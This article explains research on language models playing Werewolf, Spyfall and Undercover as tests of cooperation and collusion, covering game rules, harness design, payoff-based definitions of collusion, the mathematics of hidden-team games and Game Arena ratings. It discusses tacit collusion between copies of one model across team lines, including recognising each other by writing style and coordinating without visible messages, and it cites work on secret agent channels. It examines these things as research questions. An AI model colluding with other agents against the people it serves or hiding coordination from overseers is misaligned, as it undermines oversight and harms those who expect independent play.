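# Language models playing Werewolf and Spyfall as a test of cooperation and collusion

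## The games, and what cooperation and collusion mean in them

Werewolf and Spyfall are social deduction games, in which players with hidden roles talk and vote to find out, or conceal, who is on which side. They began as party games for people. In recent years researchers have also had language models play them, because a player has to coordinate with an ally, lie convincingly, spot liars and persuade a group to act, all within one short game. Each game also ends with a winner, so researchers can score it without anyone having to judge how well the models talked.

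Interest in these games comes partly from worries about systems in which many AI agents deal with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of such systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Werewolf produces conflict by design, and miscoordination whenever two werewolves pick different victims. Whether it also produces collusion depends on what the word means, and people use it loosely. It can refer to things as different as two werewolves voting together, two players striking a bargain, and two copies of one model quietly protecting each other across team lines.

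### One night and one day of Werewolf

Werewolf is played under many different house rules. The ones below come from the Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where Google DeepMind and Kaggle (a site for machine-learning competitions) have language models compete at chess, poker and Werewolf. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains the full rules.

Eight players are split into two werewolves (mafia, impostors or "evil" in other versions) and a village team of six: a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers. The werewolves know each other's identity, while everyone else knows only their own role. In an invented example game, Ana and Ben are the werewolves, Carla is the Seer, David is the Doctor, and Emma, Farid, Grace and Hugo are villagers.

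Night comes first, and David chooses one player to protect. He may not choose himself or protect the same player two nights in a row. He picks Emma. Carla then chooses one player to investigate, and the moderator (here a program) tells her that player's role. She picks Ana and learns that Ana is a werewolf. Last, the werewolves vote on a victim. Ana votes first tonight and names Grace. Ben sees her vote before casting his own, and he names Grace too. Since David is protecting Emma, Grace dies. If Ben had named Hugo instead, the vote would have been a tie, and under these rules a tie kills nobody.

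In the morning the moderator announces Grace's death and reveals that she was a villager. The seven survivors then speak in turn around the circle for at most two rounds, with a different player starting each day. Carla knows that Ana is a werewolf, but nobody has any reason to believe her, and Ana can claim to be the real Seer. If Carla reveals that she is the Seer, the werewolves will also know whom to kill that night. After the discussion, the players vote in turn on whom to exile from the game. The player with the most votes leaves, and the moderator reveals that player's role. If the vote is tied, nobody is exiled, and either way the next night begins.

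The village wins once it has exiled both werewolves. The werewolves win as soon as there are as many of them as surviving village players, because the village can then no longer outvote them. In a game that starts with six village players and two werewolves, this can happen as early as the end of the second day, after two successful kills and two mistaken exiles.

The limits on the Doctor are meant to stop a near-automatic village strategy that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found under the standard eight-player rules, in which the Seer announced herself immediately and the Doctor protected her every night from then on. They measured the effect of changing the rules by having one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games under each set of rules. The village won 73.4% of games under the standard rules and 72.4% when the Doctor could not protect himself. When they also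 banned repeat protection, made ties harmless and rotated the order of speaking and voting, the village won 56.7%. Another model would give other percentages, but a shift of almost 17 points from the rules alone is a good reason not to compare village win rates between harnesses with different rules.

The banned strategy is also an example of allies finding each other without a private channel. The Seer and the Doctor don't know each other's roles at the start. The Doctor can learn whom to guard from one public sentence by the Seer, but the werewolves hear it too.

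### Spyfall and Undercover

In Spyfall, one player, the spy, faces everyone else. All players see the same list of possible places, and everyone except the spy learns which one is real. The players then question each other about it. A good answer convinces the others that the speaker knows the place while giving the spy as little help as possible. The non-spies win if the group votes out the spy, and the spy wins by working out the place or if the group votes out someone innocent.

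People play Spyfall against a clock and can accuse one another at any moment. That would punish slow models, so *Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) makes the game turn-based. This version allows three to eight players, though the experiments use five, and the secret comes from a list of thirty places or foods. On each turn one player asks another a question, and whoever answered asks next. The first five turns are only for questions and follow a fixed order so that everyone speaks. On each of the next five turns, the spy may also guess the secret or wait, and then all players may vote for a suspect or abstain. The game ends if a suspect gets more than half the votes, and the result depends on whether that suspect is the spy. It also ends if the spy guesses, and a wrong guess loses. If the turns run out, the spy wins. In one example the secret was Jam Gadang, an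 Indonesian landmark, and the other players were guarded enough that the spy guessed Monas, a landmark in a different part of the country.

A side also loses if the program cannot read the output of one of its players, so some wins may come from an opponent's formatting error rather than from deduction.

Undercover, also called "Who is the Spy", is a closely related game that the television show *Happy Camp* introduced in 2012. Most players get the same word, and the spy gets a similar one. For example, the two words might be "BERT" and "GPT", both names of language models. Nobody is told which word is the common one. In each round, every player describes their word without giving it away or repeating an earlier description, and then the group votes somebody out. A player may realise they are the spy only halfway through, when other descriptions don't quite fit their word, after which they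 do best to be vague. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a four-player version for language models with one spy, who wins by lasting until only two players remain.

| | Werewolf (Game Arena) | Spyfall | Undercover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden side | two werewolves | one spy | one spy in the four-player version |
| Do players know their own side? | yes | yes | not at first |
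| Who can identify their allies at the start? | the werewolves | nobody; the spy has none | nobody |
| Private channel between allies | each other's night votes | none | none |

The werewolves are a small team who know each other and hide inside a larger group. In the usual Spyfall game, the spy is alone, and the other players are allies who cannot tell which players are on their side. Models therefore cooperate in Spyfall by recognising allies from clues that the spy also hears. Villagers in Werewolf also have to identify their allies, but with less information, because they share no secret that a clue could hint at.

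### How a language model takes a seat

A language model takes in text and produces text. A program called the harness runs the game, controls what each model sees and turns the models' text into moves. In Game Arena, the harness keeps a log of events, with a rule for who may see each one. For example, Ben can see Ana's night vote but the villagers cannot, and only Carla can see the result of her investigation.

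When a player has to act, the harness assembles a prompt with four parts. The first gives the rules, the player's role and an instruction to put the team's victory above the player's own survival. The second describes the current state of the game, including anything the player knows privately. The third is a chronological record of everything the player has witnessed and its own earlier reasoning. The fourth gives the current task, such as casting a vote. The model replies with private reasoning and an action. Researchers keep the reasoning for analysis, but no other player sees it. The action is a message to the group, a vote, or the name of a player to protect, investigate or kill.

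Software problems can look like bad strategy. If the harness still cannot parse a model's reply after several retries, the player forfeits the turn. If the game record exceeds the model's context window, the harness keeps only the latest three quarters and tries again, so the model may act without information from the first day.

The same model can play several seats. Wibowo and colleagues give all four non-spy seats to copies of one model and the spy's seat to a different model, and treat each copy as an independent player. The copies share whatever habits their training gave them, but not what each has seen or thought during the game. Self-play in Game Arena puts copies, under pseudonyms, on both sides of every game.

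Harnesses differ most in how allies can communicate. Game Arena's rules, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe them, include no werewolf chat. Ana and Ben can secretly share only one name each per night. They cannot settle on a story for the next morning or agree which of them will accuse the other to look innocent. If their daytime lies fit together, each has guessed what the other would do or inferred it from what the other said publicly. Spyfall's non-spies cannot communicate secretly at all. At the other extreme, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) built a harness for Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing card game, in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. Two players who both consent can exchange written messages that the other two never see.

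When allies have a private chat, researchers may be able to read their plan there. In Game Arena, researchers have to reconstruct any plan from votes, public speeches and the two allies' separate private reasoning, so they can mistake a coincidence for a plan.

### Coordination, alliance and collusion

*Coordination* means allied players adapting their actions to one another's to pursue a shared goal set by the rules. Examples are Ben naming Grace because Ana did, and a Doctor guarding a player who has just claimed to be the Seer.

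An *alliance* is an agreement between players to help each other even though the rules do not put them on the same team. In Liar's Bar, which has no teams, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and only the next player may challenge the claim. Two of the four players would have an alliance if they promised, in front of everyone, not to challenge each other's bluffs. The other two might resent it, but they would know about it and could form their own.

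*Collusion* is coordination by some players, usually secret, that benefits them at the expense of others who expect independent play. If the same two players make the same promise over a hidden channel, each of the others keeps playing as though against three independent opponents and does worse as a result.

The difference between cooperation and collusion here depends mostly on what the other players expect. Villagers know from the rules that two werewolves are plotting against them, and they play accordingly. But they have no warning that Emma might be going easy on Ana because the same model plays both.

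### A definition in terms of payoffs

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) formally defines collusion, and Zeng and Rudzicz restate that definition and apply it to language models. The definition is based on what players gain and lose, not on their intentions.

Let $\pi$ be a joint policy, meaning a full description of how every player acts in every situation. Player $k$'s expected payoff under it is

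$$U^k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t r_t^k\right],$$

where $r_t^k$ is the reward the player gets at step $t$, the discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less, and the expectation averages over chance: the deal, and any randomness in how players act. If the only reward is 1 for a win and there is no discounting, $U^k$ is simply the probability of winning.

Now compare a baseline $\pi$ with some other way of playing, $\pi'$. The new policy is *weakly collusive*, for a set of colluders $C$ against a set of victims $V$, if and only if

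- $C$ and $V$ do not overlap, $C$ has at least two members and $V$ has at least one;
- $U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi)$ for every colluder $j$ in $C$;
- $U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi)$ for every victim $i$ in $V$.

Every colluder does better than in the baseline, and every victim does worse. *Strong* collusion also requires both $\pi$ and $\pi'$ to be Nash equilibria, meaning no player could gain by changing only their own policy. Zeng and Rudzicz test only the weak form because language models may not play equilibria.

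Whether the formula counts the werewolves' teamwork as collusion depends on the baseline. If the baseline is ordinary Werewolf, in which the rules make the werewolves a team, then Ana and Ben voting together is already part of $\pi$. It changes nobody's payoff, so there is no collusion. But the baseline could instead be a game in which the two werewolves ignore each other and each names one of the six village players at random. On the first night they would agree one time in six, and otherwise they would tie and kill nobody. Against that baseline, letting Ben copy Ana's vote makes an agreed target six times as likely. We should expect both werewolves to win more often and all six village players to win less often, so the formula would count normal Werewolf as collusion. The formula therefore shows that the werewolves are not colluding only when it is combined with the sensible baseline, which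 is the play that the rules lead everyone to expect.

In the next case, copies of one model play Ana and Emma. Ana never votes to kill Emma at night, and Emma never votes to exile Ana. In the baseline, each plays for her own team, as the other players expect. If the payoff is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, this arrangement cannot meet the definition of collusion, although it looks like an obvious case. Ana and Emma are on opposing teams, so exactly one of them wins. Their payoffs add up to 1 whatever anybody does, so they cannot both rise. This is still true if the roles are reshuffled over many games, because the sum is 1 in every game that puts the two on opposite sides.

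The definition does fit once the payoff includes something that both can gain, such as staying alive. Say that a player earns 1 for winning and another 0.5 for surviving to the end. With invented numbers, the pact might work out like this:

| Player | Wins, before → after | Survives, before → after | Payoff, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (werewolf) | 45% → 50% | 30% → 45% | 0.600 → 0.725 |
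| Emma (villager, same model as Ana) | 55% → 50% | 30% → 60% | 0.700 → 0.800 |
| Hugo (villager, another model) | 55% → 50% | 30% → 25% | 0.700 → 0.625 |

Emma's team loses more often, but she still gains overall because she survives longer. Ana and Emma are the colluders and Hugo is a victim. Ben need not be either, since the definition does not require every player to be a colluder or a victim. The scoring in Liar's Bar already includes survival in the payoff, giving 3 points to the last survivor and taking 2 from a player on elimination. Game Arena instead instructs the models in its prompts that team victory comes first. If team victory were the only payoff, Emma would be a villager who plays badly, and her pact with Ana would not count as collusion under the formula.

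Other definitions would count it as collusion. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines collusion as an agent's failure to stick to its assigned role because of interaction with other agents. Emma's role is to help exile werewolves, and she doesn't do it because of Ana. The definition in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires secret coordination that departs from the designer's intended rules and benefits the colluders at others' expense. It explicitly includes tacit coordination, which involves no messages and is the only kind available to a werewolf and a villager without a private channel.

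Ignoring intentions also has drawbacks. Two players whose styles happen to suit each other can satisfy the payoff definition by accident, and two who plot together but fail do not satisfy it. The definition also leaves out secrecy, which is central to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026). That paper is concerned with agents that coordinate without any sign of it in the transcript of what they say to each other.

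A test of whether copies of a model collude across team lines needs comparison games at least as much as games with copies in them. If Emma, a villager, spares Ana, a werewolf, that is weak evidence of collusion, because villagers often fail to suspect werewolves. Stronger evidence would be that copies spare each other more often than different models do in the same seats and roles. When players have pseudonyms, copies would also need some way to recognise each other, presumably by how they write.

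## What mathematics says about a hidden team

The simplest baseline for comparing games is a village that learns nothing from the discussion and exiles somebody at random each day. If Carla and David were ordinary villagers in Game Arena's eight-player game, two werewolves would face six villagers and nobody would have a special role. The werewolves would kill a villager on the first night, leaving seven players for the first vote.

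- With probability 2/7, the village exiles a werewolf. Another villager dies that night, so one werewolf now faces four villagers. The village catches the last werewolf at once with probability 1/5. If it misses (4/5), one more villager dies and the last vote succeeds with probability 1/3. From here the village wins with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15.
- With probability 5/7, the village exiles one of its own. After the next night, two werewolves face three villagers. A second mistake would leave two against two, which is a win for the werewolves, so the village has to hit a werewolf now (2/5) and again at the last vote (1/3). From here it wins with probability 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15.

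$$\frac{2}{7}\cdot\frac{7}{15}+\frac{5}{7}\cdot\frac{2}{15}=\frac{24}{105}=\frac{8}{35}\approx 23\%$$

Villages in Game Arena self-play won far more often than this, but they had a Seer and a Doctor, so we can't credit the whole gap to good discussion.

Adding a villager can lower the village's chance of winning. If a ninth player joins as a villager, the baseline falls to 5/32, or about 16%, because each random exile is less likely to hit a werewolf and the village gets no extra vote before the game ends. *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) shows that the village's chance alternately rises and falls as villagers are added one at a time, whatever the size of the game. Under the paper's rules, which start with a day, a lone werewolf wins 37.5% of games with four players and 40.6% of games with nine.

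A village that may skip a vote can avoid the problem. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) proves that a village with no Seer facing one werewolf should skip only the first vote, and only if the number of players is even. Skipping the first vote would also bring the nine-player village back to 8/35.

### What voting as a bloc is worth

Suppose two werewolves, Ana and Ben, are left with three villagers, Emma, Farid and Hugo, and all five vote at the same moment. Exiling a player at random would remove a werewolf with probability 2/5. But suppose Ana and Ben both vote for Emma, while each villager votes for one of the other four players at random. Emma already has two votes, so Ana is exiled only if all three villagers vote for her, which has probability (1/4)³ = 1/64. Ben's chance is the same, so the village exiles a werewolf with probability 1/32, or about 3%.

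This assumes that a tie exiles nobody, as in Game Arena. If ties are broken at random, as in several of the mathematical papers, the figure is 9/64, or 14%. Under either rule, two matching votes have a large influence when the other three are scattered.

The villagers can undo this without knowing who the werewolves are. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) gives the procedure. The players are numbered 1 to 5, and everyone simultaneously announces a number from 0 to 4. They add up the announced numbers, take the remainder after dividing by 5, add 1, and vote for the player with the resulting number. The result is random as long as one person picks at random. Three villagers who keep to the agreement outvote two werewolves, so the chance of exiling a werewolf is 2/5 again.

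Players have to announce their numbers simultaneously. In Game Arena they speak in turn, so a werewolf who spoke last could choose a number so that the sum selects a villager.

Braverman and colleagues also prove that a village without a Seer cannot do better than this. The werewolves can follow any plan the villagers adopt, behaving exactly like villagers until they hold a majority. Before that, no plan can pick them out, so each exile is as good as random. The werewolves, in turn, cannot change the result of a vote while the villagers are a majority and vote together.

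This argument has a small gap when the two sides are equal in number, in games where the werewolves have not already won at that point. *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) considers two werewolves and two villagers facing a vote. If the random number picks a werewolf, both werewolves can break the agreement and vote for a villager, forcing a tie. This raises their chance of winning from 3/4 to 7/8. It cannot happen in Game Arena, where the werewolves win as soon as the game reaches two against two.

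### How large the hidden team has to be

Braverman and colleagues show that when both sides play their best strategy, random exile, the number of werewolves that makes a fair game grows only with the square root of the number of players. Let $R$ be the number of players and $M = \eta\sqrt{R}$ the number of werewolves, with no Seer. For each fixed $\eta$ and large enough $R$, the werewolves' chance of winning lies between two bounds that depend only on $\eta$, both strictly between 0 and 1. The lower bound approaches 1 as $\eta$ grows, and the upper bound approaches 0 as $\eta$ shrinks. In their simulations, the two sides were evenly matched at about $0.643\sqrt{R}$ werewolves, or about 64 in a town of 10,000.

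Part of the proof follows the quantity

$$X_t=\frac{M_t(M_t-1)}{R_t},$$

where $M_t$ and $R_t$ are the numbers of werewolves and players left after $t$ days and nights. A day and a night together remove two players, and the day removes a werewolf with probability $M_t/R_t$. If you work out the average of $X_{t+1}$, it comes to exactly $X_t$, so $X$ has no tendency to drift up or down (it is a martingale). It starts near $\eta^2$. For the werewolves to reach half of a still sizeable group, $X$ would have to become large, and a quantity that starts small and doesn't drift rarely does. A similar argument with a more complicated quantity shows that large teams usually win.

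Migdał gives a quicker way to see where the square root comes from. If a game starts with $N$ players, $M$ of them werewolves, the average number of surviving werewolves after $t$ rounds is roughly $M\sqrt{1-2t/N}$. When one player is left, this average is $M/\sqrt{N}$, so a team much smaller than $\sqrt{N}$ has usually died out by then.

*A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (Yao, 2008) argues that the square-root theorem does not establish its conclusion. Its counterexample is a winning probability, $M/(R+M)$, meant to satisfy the theorem but behave quite differently. This looks like a misreading, because the bounds in the counterexample depend on $R$, and the theorem requires bounds that don't. Yao's replacement upper bound is also slightly too low for small games. One werewolf against two villagers wins 2/3 of the time, but the bound is 58%. The square-root result still holds, since Migdał's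 exact formula also leads to it.

The werewolves have an advantage partly because they act both day and night, while the villagers act only by day. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that if the villagers acted in a fraction $\alpha$ of all rounds, an even game would need about $R^{\alpha}$ werewolves. Yao generalised the bounds to support this conjecture. With two days for every night, for instance, an even game would need on the order of $R^{2/3}$ werewolves.

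### What one Seer changes

Braverman and colleagues prove that in a large game with even one Seer, the werewolves need a fixed share of all players to have a reasonable chance of winning. The theorem covers werewolf teams of up to 1/49 of the players, and the werewolves' chance of winning approaches zero as their share does. It assumes that players can vote anonymously and send each other private messages, neither of which Game Arena allows.

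The Seer's most useful knowledge is who is innocent. A Seer is unlikely to live long enough to find all the werewolves, and even if half of a large team is found, the other half can still beat villagers who know nothing. So the Seer investigates people at random for a while, sends every cleared villager an encrypted list of the others, and then asks the whole village to exile the Seer. Exile reveals a player's identity, so the cleared villagers know the list is genuine. From then on, they beat the werewolves by working as a hidden team themselves. They secretly agree on a target outside the list and decide the anonymous vote, while the remaining villagers abstain.

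Braverman and colleagues also describe a weaker version with no secrets. The Seer waits until the cleared players are more than half of those alive, then announces their names publicly. The cleared players can then vote out everyone else. This version often fails because the Seer dies first, but a language model could do everything it requires in an ordinary speech.

For one werewolf and one Seer, Brand finds the best possible play exactly. The Seer anonymously sends out a random ordering of all the other players, encrypted and split into pieces so that the werewolf cannot see upcoming names. The village exiles players from the front of the order, while the Seer investigates from the back. The village therefore never wastes a vote on the Seer or on a player the Seer has cleared, and the werewolf doesn't learn who the Seer is. In a five-player game that starts with a day, this cuts the werewolf's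 chance of winning from 8/15 to 1/6. In larger games with n players, the chances Brand computes approach 1/n when n is odd and 1.5/n when n is even, though nobody has proved that this pattern continues.

The method relies on there being only one werewolf. If the werewolf also claims to be the Seer, everyone except the two claimants is cleared, and in a game of five or more players the village can exile both in turn. If the werewolf poses as a villager, the one Seer claim must be true. With two werewolves, one could claim to be the Seer while the other poses as a villager, which neither could do alone. The best play against such a pair is still unknown.

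### Equilibria when roles are hidden

These results concern particular strategies in one game. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, define optimal play for the whole class of games in which an informed minority hides among an uninformed majority. They treat each player as two people, one who acts if the deal puts the player on the majority's side and one who acts otherwise. A *hidden-role equilibrium* is then a strategy for the majority that achieves

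$$\max_{x}\,\min_{y}\;u(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the majority's way of playing, $y$ is the hidden team's, and $u$ is the majority's payoff. The hidden team knows $x$ and makes its best reply as a team. A Nash equilibrium would be too weak here, because it only rules out improvements by one player at a time, and two allies may need to change together.

The order matters because if the werewolves had to commit first, the villagers could agree on a password that the werewolves didn't know, and anyone who failed to say it would be exposed. Carminati and colleagues also give a smaller example of the same effect. Three players, two good and one bad, must elect one of themselves, and the good side wins if the elected player is good. When the good players' cards are identical, the bad player can pose as good, and the good side wins at most 2/3 of the time. If instead one good card has an A printed on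 it and the other a B, and everyone announces their letter, the bad player has to copy a letter or stay silent. Any letter that only one player announces then belongs to a good player, so the good side always wins by electing that player.

The main theorem gives conditions under which a computer can find the value of a hidden-role game efficiently (in polynomial time). The number of players must be fixed, players must have private channels, and the hidden team must be less than half of the group and coordinate as perfectly as if one player controlled it. The proof begins with an imaginary mediator who is always on the majority's side. Everyone reports to the mediator and receives a recommended action. Hidden players can lie, but only by sending reports that an honest player could also have sent, which reduces the problem to a two-player game. Cryptography then lets the players simulate the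 mediator themselves, as long as most of them are honest. Without private channels, or with a hidden team that isn't perfectly coordinated, the problem becomes computationally hard.

Carminati and colleagues also measure how much hiding the roles can lower the majority's chance of winning. In games that the majority would certainly win if everyone's side were public, hiding the roles at worst divides that chance by the number of possible hidden teams. With two werewolves among eight players, that number is 28. In Werewolf without special roles, the village's chance falls much less, from certainty to 8/35, a factor of about 4.4.

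Researchers have solved small versions of Avalon, a related game in which players choose teams for missions and hidden opponents try to sabotage them. With five players and no special roles, the good side wins 30% of the time under optimal play. Adding Merlin, a good player who knows the opponents, raises this to 67%, even though the opponents can still win at the end by guessing who Merlin is. If one opponent is hidden from Merlin, the good side's win rate falls to 41%.

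### One Night Ultimate Werewolf, with and without talk

So far, players have talked only to exchange numbers and lists. In *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) study talk meant to change beliefs. They use One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which has one night, one discussion and one vote, and lets players' cards change hands. Their example has two werewolves, Ana and Ben, and a Robber, who may swap cards with either of them at night and look at the new card. Whoever holds a werewolf card at the end is a werewolf, even if they don't know it. The village side wins if a werewolf dies in the vote. Each player gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing.

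They look for *perfect Bayesian equilibria*, in which each player's strategy is the best one given their beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with everyone's strategies. Without discussion, they find one in which the Robber swaps cards with Ana or Ben at random and votes for the player they robbed, while Ana and Ben vote for each other. Ana's vote makes sense whichever card was taken, because the swap moves either her or Ben to the village side and leaves the other a werewolf. The robbed player gets two votes and dies, so the Robber, now a werewolf, always wins, and Ana and Ben each win half the time.

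After discussion, Ana and Ben believe with probability $\alpha$ that the Robber did not swap. For $\alpha$ between 1/4 and 1/2, and with some limits on their other beliefs, there is a voting equilibrium in which each votes for the Robber with probability $q=(1-2\alpha)/(2\alpha)$. The Robber's expected payoff is $1-q-q^2$.

| Belief that no swap happened ($\alpha$) | Chance that each votes for the Robber ($q$) | Robber's expected payoff |
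|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | −1 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Ana and Ben vote for the Robber less when they are more confident that the Robber is still on the village side, which seems odd. This happens because, in an equilibrium with random choices, each player's probabilities leave the others indifferent between their options.

Jin and colleagues conclude that discussion is pivotal, and their result shows that the same night can end very differently depending on what the werewolves believe. But the Robber already had the maximum payoff of 1 in silence, so in this example discussion cannot raise it. They also take $\alpha$ as given, without explaining how any speech would produce it. If everybody ignores the discussion, the silent equilibrium remains.

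They then trained a policy that chooses among six discussion tactics, such as honest evidence or a deceptive accusation, for a language model to put into words. In five-player games against agents based on Gemini, a player using this policy won 70% of the time, compared with 40% for a plainly prompted model and 62% for a model that chose its own tactics. Each evaluation had only 30 games, so the difference between 70% and 62% may be noise.

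### What the models of play leave out

The theorems on random exile assume that a werewolf can imitate a villager perfectly. Real werewolves may give themselves away by hesitating, defending an ally too eagerly or revealing something they shouldn't know. Migdał leaves out the debate because it is hard to formalise, and notes that real players also differ in influence and get carried away by witch-hunts. None of the theorems covers a werewolf who persuades villagers to exile one of their own.

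These analyses also assume that players make no mistakes. In Wang and Brand's protocols, anyone who visibly breaks the rules must be a werewolf, and the village exiles them immediately. A village of language models that followed these protocols might exile innocent players for arithmetic errors. Optimal play is also very different from conversation. Carminati and colleagues expect it to involve cryptographic protocols, so a model that argues well in English could still be far from optimal.

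The theory assumes that villagers have no password, but a language model's writing style could act as one. If one model plays the whole village and another plays both werewolves, a recognisable style could separate the teams much as the letters A and B did. The Spyfall experiments of Wibowo and colleagues may have this problem, since one model played all four non-spy seats and another played the spy. The problem disappears in self-play, because all the players write alike.

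Still, the imitation argument makes a village win rate of 8/35, about 23%, a useful yardstick for language models in the eight-player game without special roles. No village can beat that rate against werewolves who imitate villagers perfectly. If a village wins clearly more often, its werewolves are giving themselves away or making mistakes. If it wins clearly less often, its votes are worse than random, perhaps because the werewolves vote as a bloc or persuade the villagers. Detecting such differences takes a fair number of games, because over 100 games luck alone can easily put the observed win rate eight points above or below a true rate of 23%.

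## Tournaments between models

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had eight leading models from early 2026 play 31,472 games of Werewolf with and against each other in Game Arena. The program deals the roles at random, so the luck of having good or bad allies largely averages out over many games. A tournament this large can show which models help a team win, but it is much harder to tell from the results how they help, or whether cooperation plays any part.

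### How Game Arena rates a single player

Comparing models by plain win rate would be unfair because the village side has an advantage. In self-play under the standard rules, the same model won about 73% of the time on the village side and 27% on the werewolf side. A model that happened to play more games as a werewolf would look worse than it was.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore start with a separate win rate for every model in every role. Let $v(m,r)$ be the share of games that model $m$ won when it held role $r$. They then set up an imaginary game, which they call a meta-game, in which two players each choose a model, $A$ and $B$, and a third player chooses a role $r$. The payoffs are

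$$u_A = v(A,r)-v(B,r),\qquad u_B=-u_A,\qquad u_{\text{role}}=|u_A|.$$

The two model choosers compete to name the better model for the role, while the role chooser earns most by picking a role in which the two models' win rates differ widely. In a hypothetical example, one model wins 60% of its games as Seer and another wins 50%, while both win 45% as werewolves. Picking the Seer earns the role chooser 0.10, and picking the werewolf earns nothing. A role in which all models do equally well therefore has little effect on the ratings, however often it comes up.

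The next step is to solve the meta-game for a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a referee draws a role and two models according to known probabilities and tells each player only what that player should choose, and no player can expect to gain by choosing something else. Many sets of probabilities usually meet this condition. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability over models and roles as evenly as the condition allows. A Nash equilibrium might put all its probability on a single role, and the ranking would then depend on chance results in that role's games.

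A model's rating is its average advantage over the opponents and roles that the equilibrium selects. A model that is worse than some rival in every role is never worth choosing, so the equilibrium gives it no weight as an opponent. The rating therefore measures each model mainly against the best ones, so the top rating is close to zero and the others are negative.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also account for chance before solving the meta-game. They treat each win rate as a bell curve and replace the difference between two rates with the probability that a draw from $A$'s curve beats a draw from $B$'s. As printed, the width of each curve is the standard deviation of a single game's result, $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, where $v$ is the win rate. Win rates of 60% and 50% then give a probability of only about 56%. If the width were instead the uncertainty of a win rate estimated from 1,000 games, the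 probability would be almost 100%. The ratings are therefore safer to read as an order with rough distances than as percentages of games won.

| Model | Equilibrium rating (95% interval) | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
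| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (fixed) |

The intervals come from repeating the whole calculation 1,000 times, each time on 31,472 games drawn with replacement from the record. Elo is a chess rating in which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Here one model beats another when it wins a game that the other loses. On the usual Elo scale, Gemini 3 Pro's 151-point lead over GPT-5 mini means that it would win about 70% of the games that one of them wins and the other loses. Its 27-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash corresponds to 54%. Both ratings put the models in the same order, but some neighbours have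 almost the same scores, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Grok models.

The two Gemini models contribute positively in all four roles, while GPT-5 mini contributes negatively in all four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning score badly as Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that they have trouble sharing private knowledge without attracting suspicion. That may be so, but a Seer could also score badly by investigating the wrong players or sharing its findings a day late.

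In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the leaderboard, Kelly (2026) credits the Gemini models with noticing when players' claims don't match their votes and using this to build consensus among teammates. The ratings contain no evidence for or against this. Google DeepMind also helps run the platform on which its own models came first, although anyone can check the result in the public game records.

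On April 2, 2026, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.4 had entered the leaderboard and taken the lead with a rating of 0.078%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at −0.378%. These ratings come without intervals. They also depend on which models are competing, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5.4 plays better than Gemini 3 Pro did when it was rated 0.10%.

### What the rules do to the village's teamwork

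Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute the village's high win rate under the standard rules to the partnership between Seer and Doctor. The two intermediate steps toward the final rules in their self-play study make this explanation less convincing. Each row below adds to the changes in the rows above it.

| Rules | Village wins (500 games each) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| The Doctor may not protect himself | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
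| Tied votes remove nobody; speaking and voting follow a fixed order | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
| The Doctor may not protect the same player on consecutive nights; the order rotates | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

The village lost almost 12 points when ties became harmless and the order became fixed, while the Doctor could still guard the Seer every night. The last change introduced a rotating order and banned repeat protection, a rule aimed at the partnership between the Doctor and the Seer. The village then lost another 3.9 points, which could be chance with 500 games per rule set. The village's success therefore depends heavily on the rules, but these figures don't show that guarding the Seer was the main reason for it.

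The tie rule may matter more than it seems to. Under the standard rules, a village that splits its vote still exiles one of the tied players, who may be a werewolf. If a tie exiles no one, the village loses that day's chance to remove a werewolf. The werewolves lose little from the same rule at night, because each can see the other's vote and match it. But the study changed the tie rule and the speaking order together, so its results don't show how much each one mattered.

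The ban may have had so little effect because the game is short. Suppose Carla, the Seer, reveals herself on the first day. David can guard her on the second night, so she reports again on the second day. On the third night he has to guard somebody else, and the werewolves can kill her. By then two exiles and three kills will usually have reduced the eight players to three, with one vote left, so the village loses only one report because of the ban.

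### Looking for teamwork in the results

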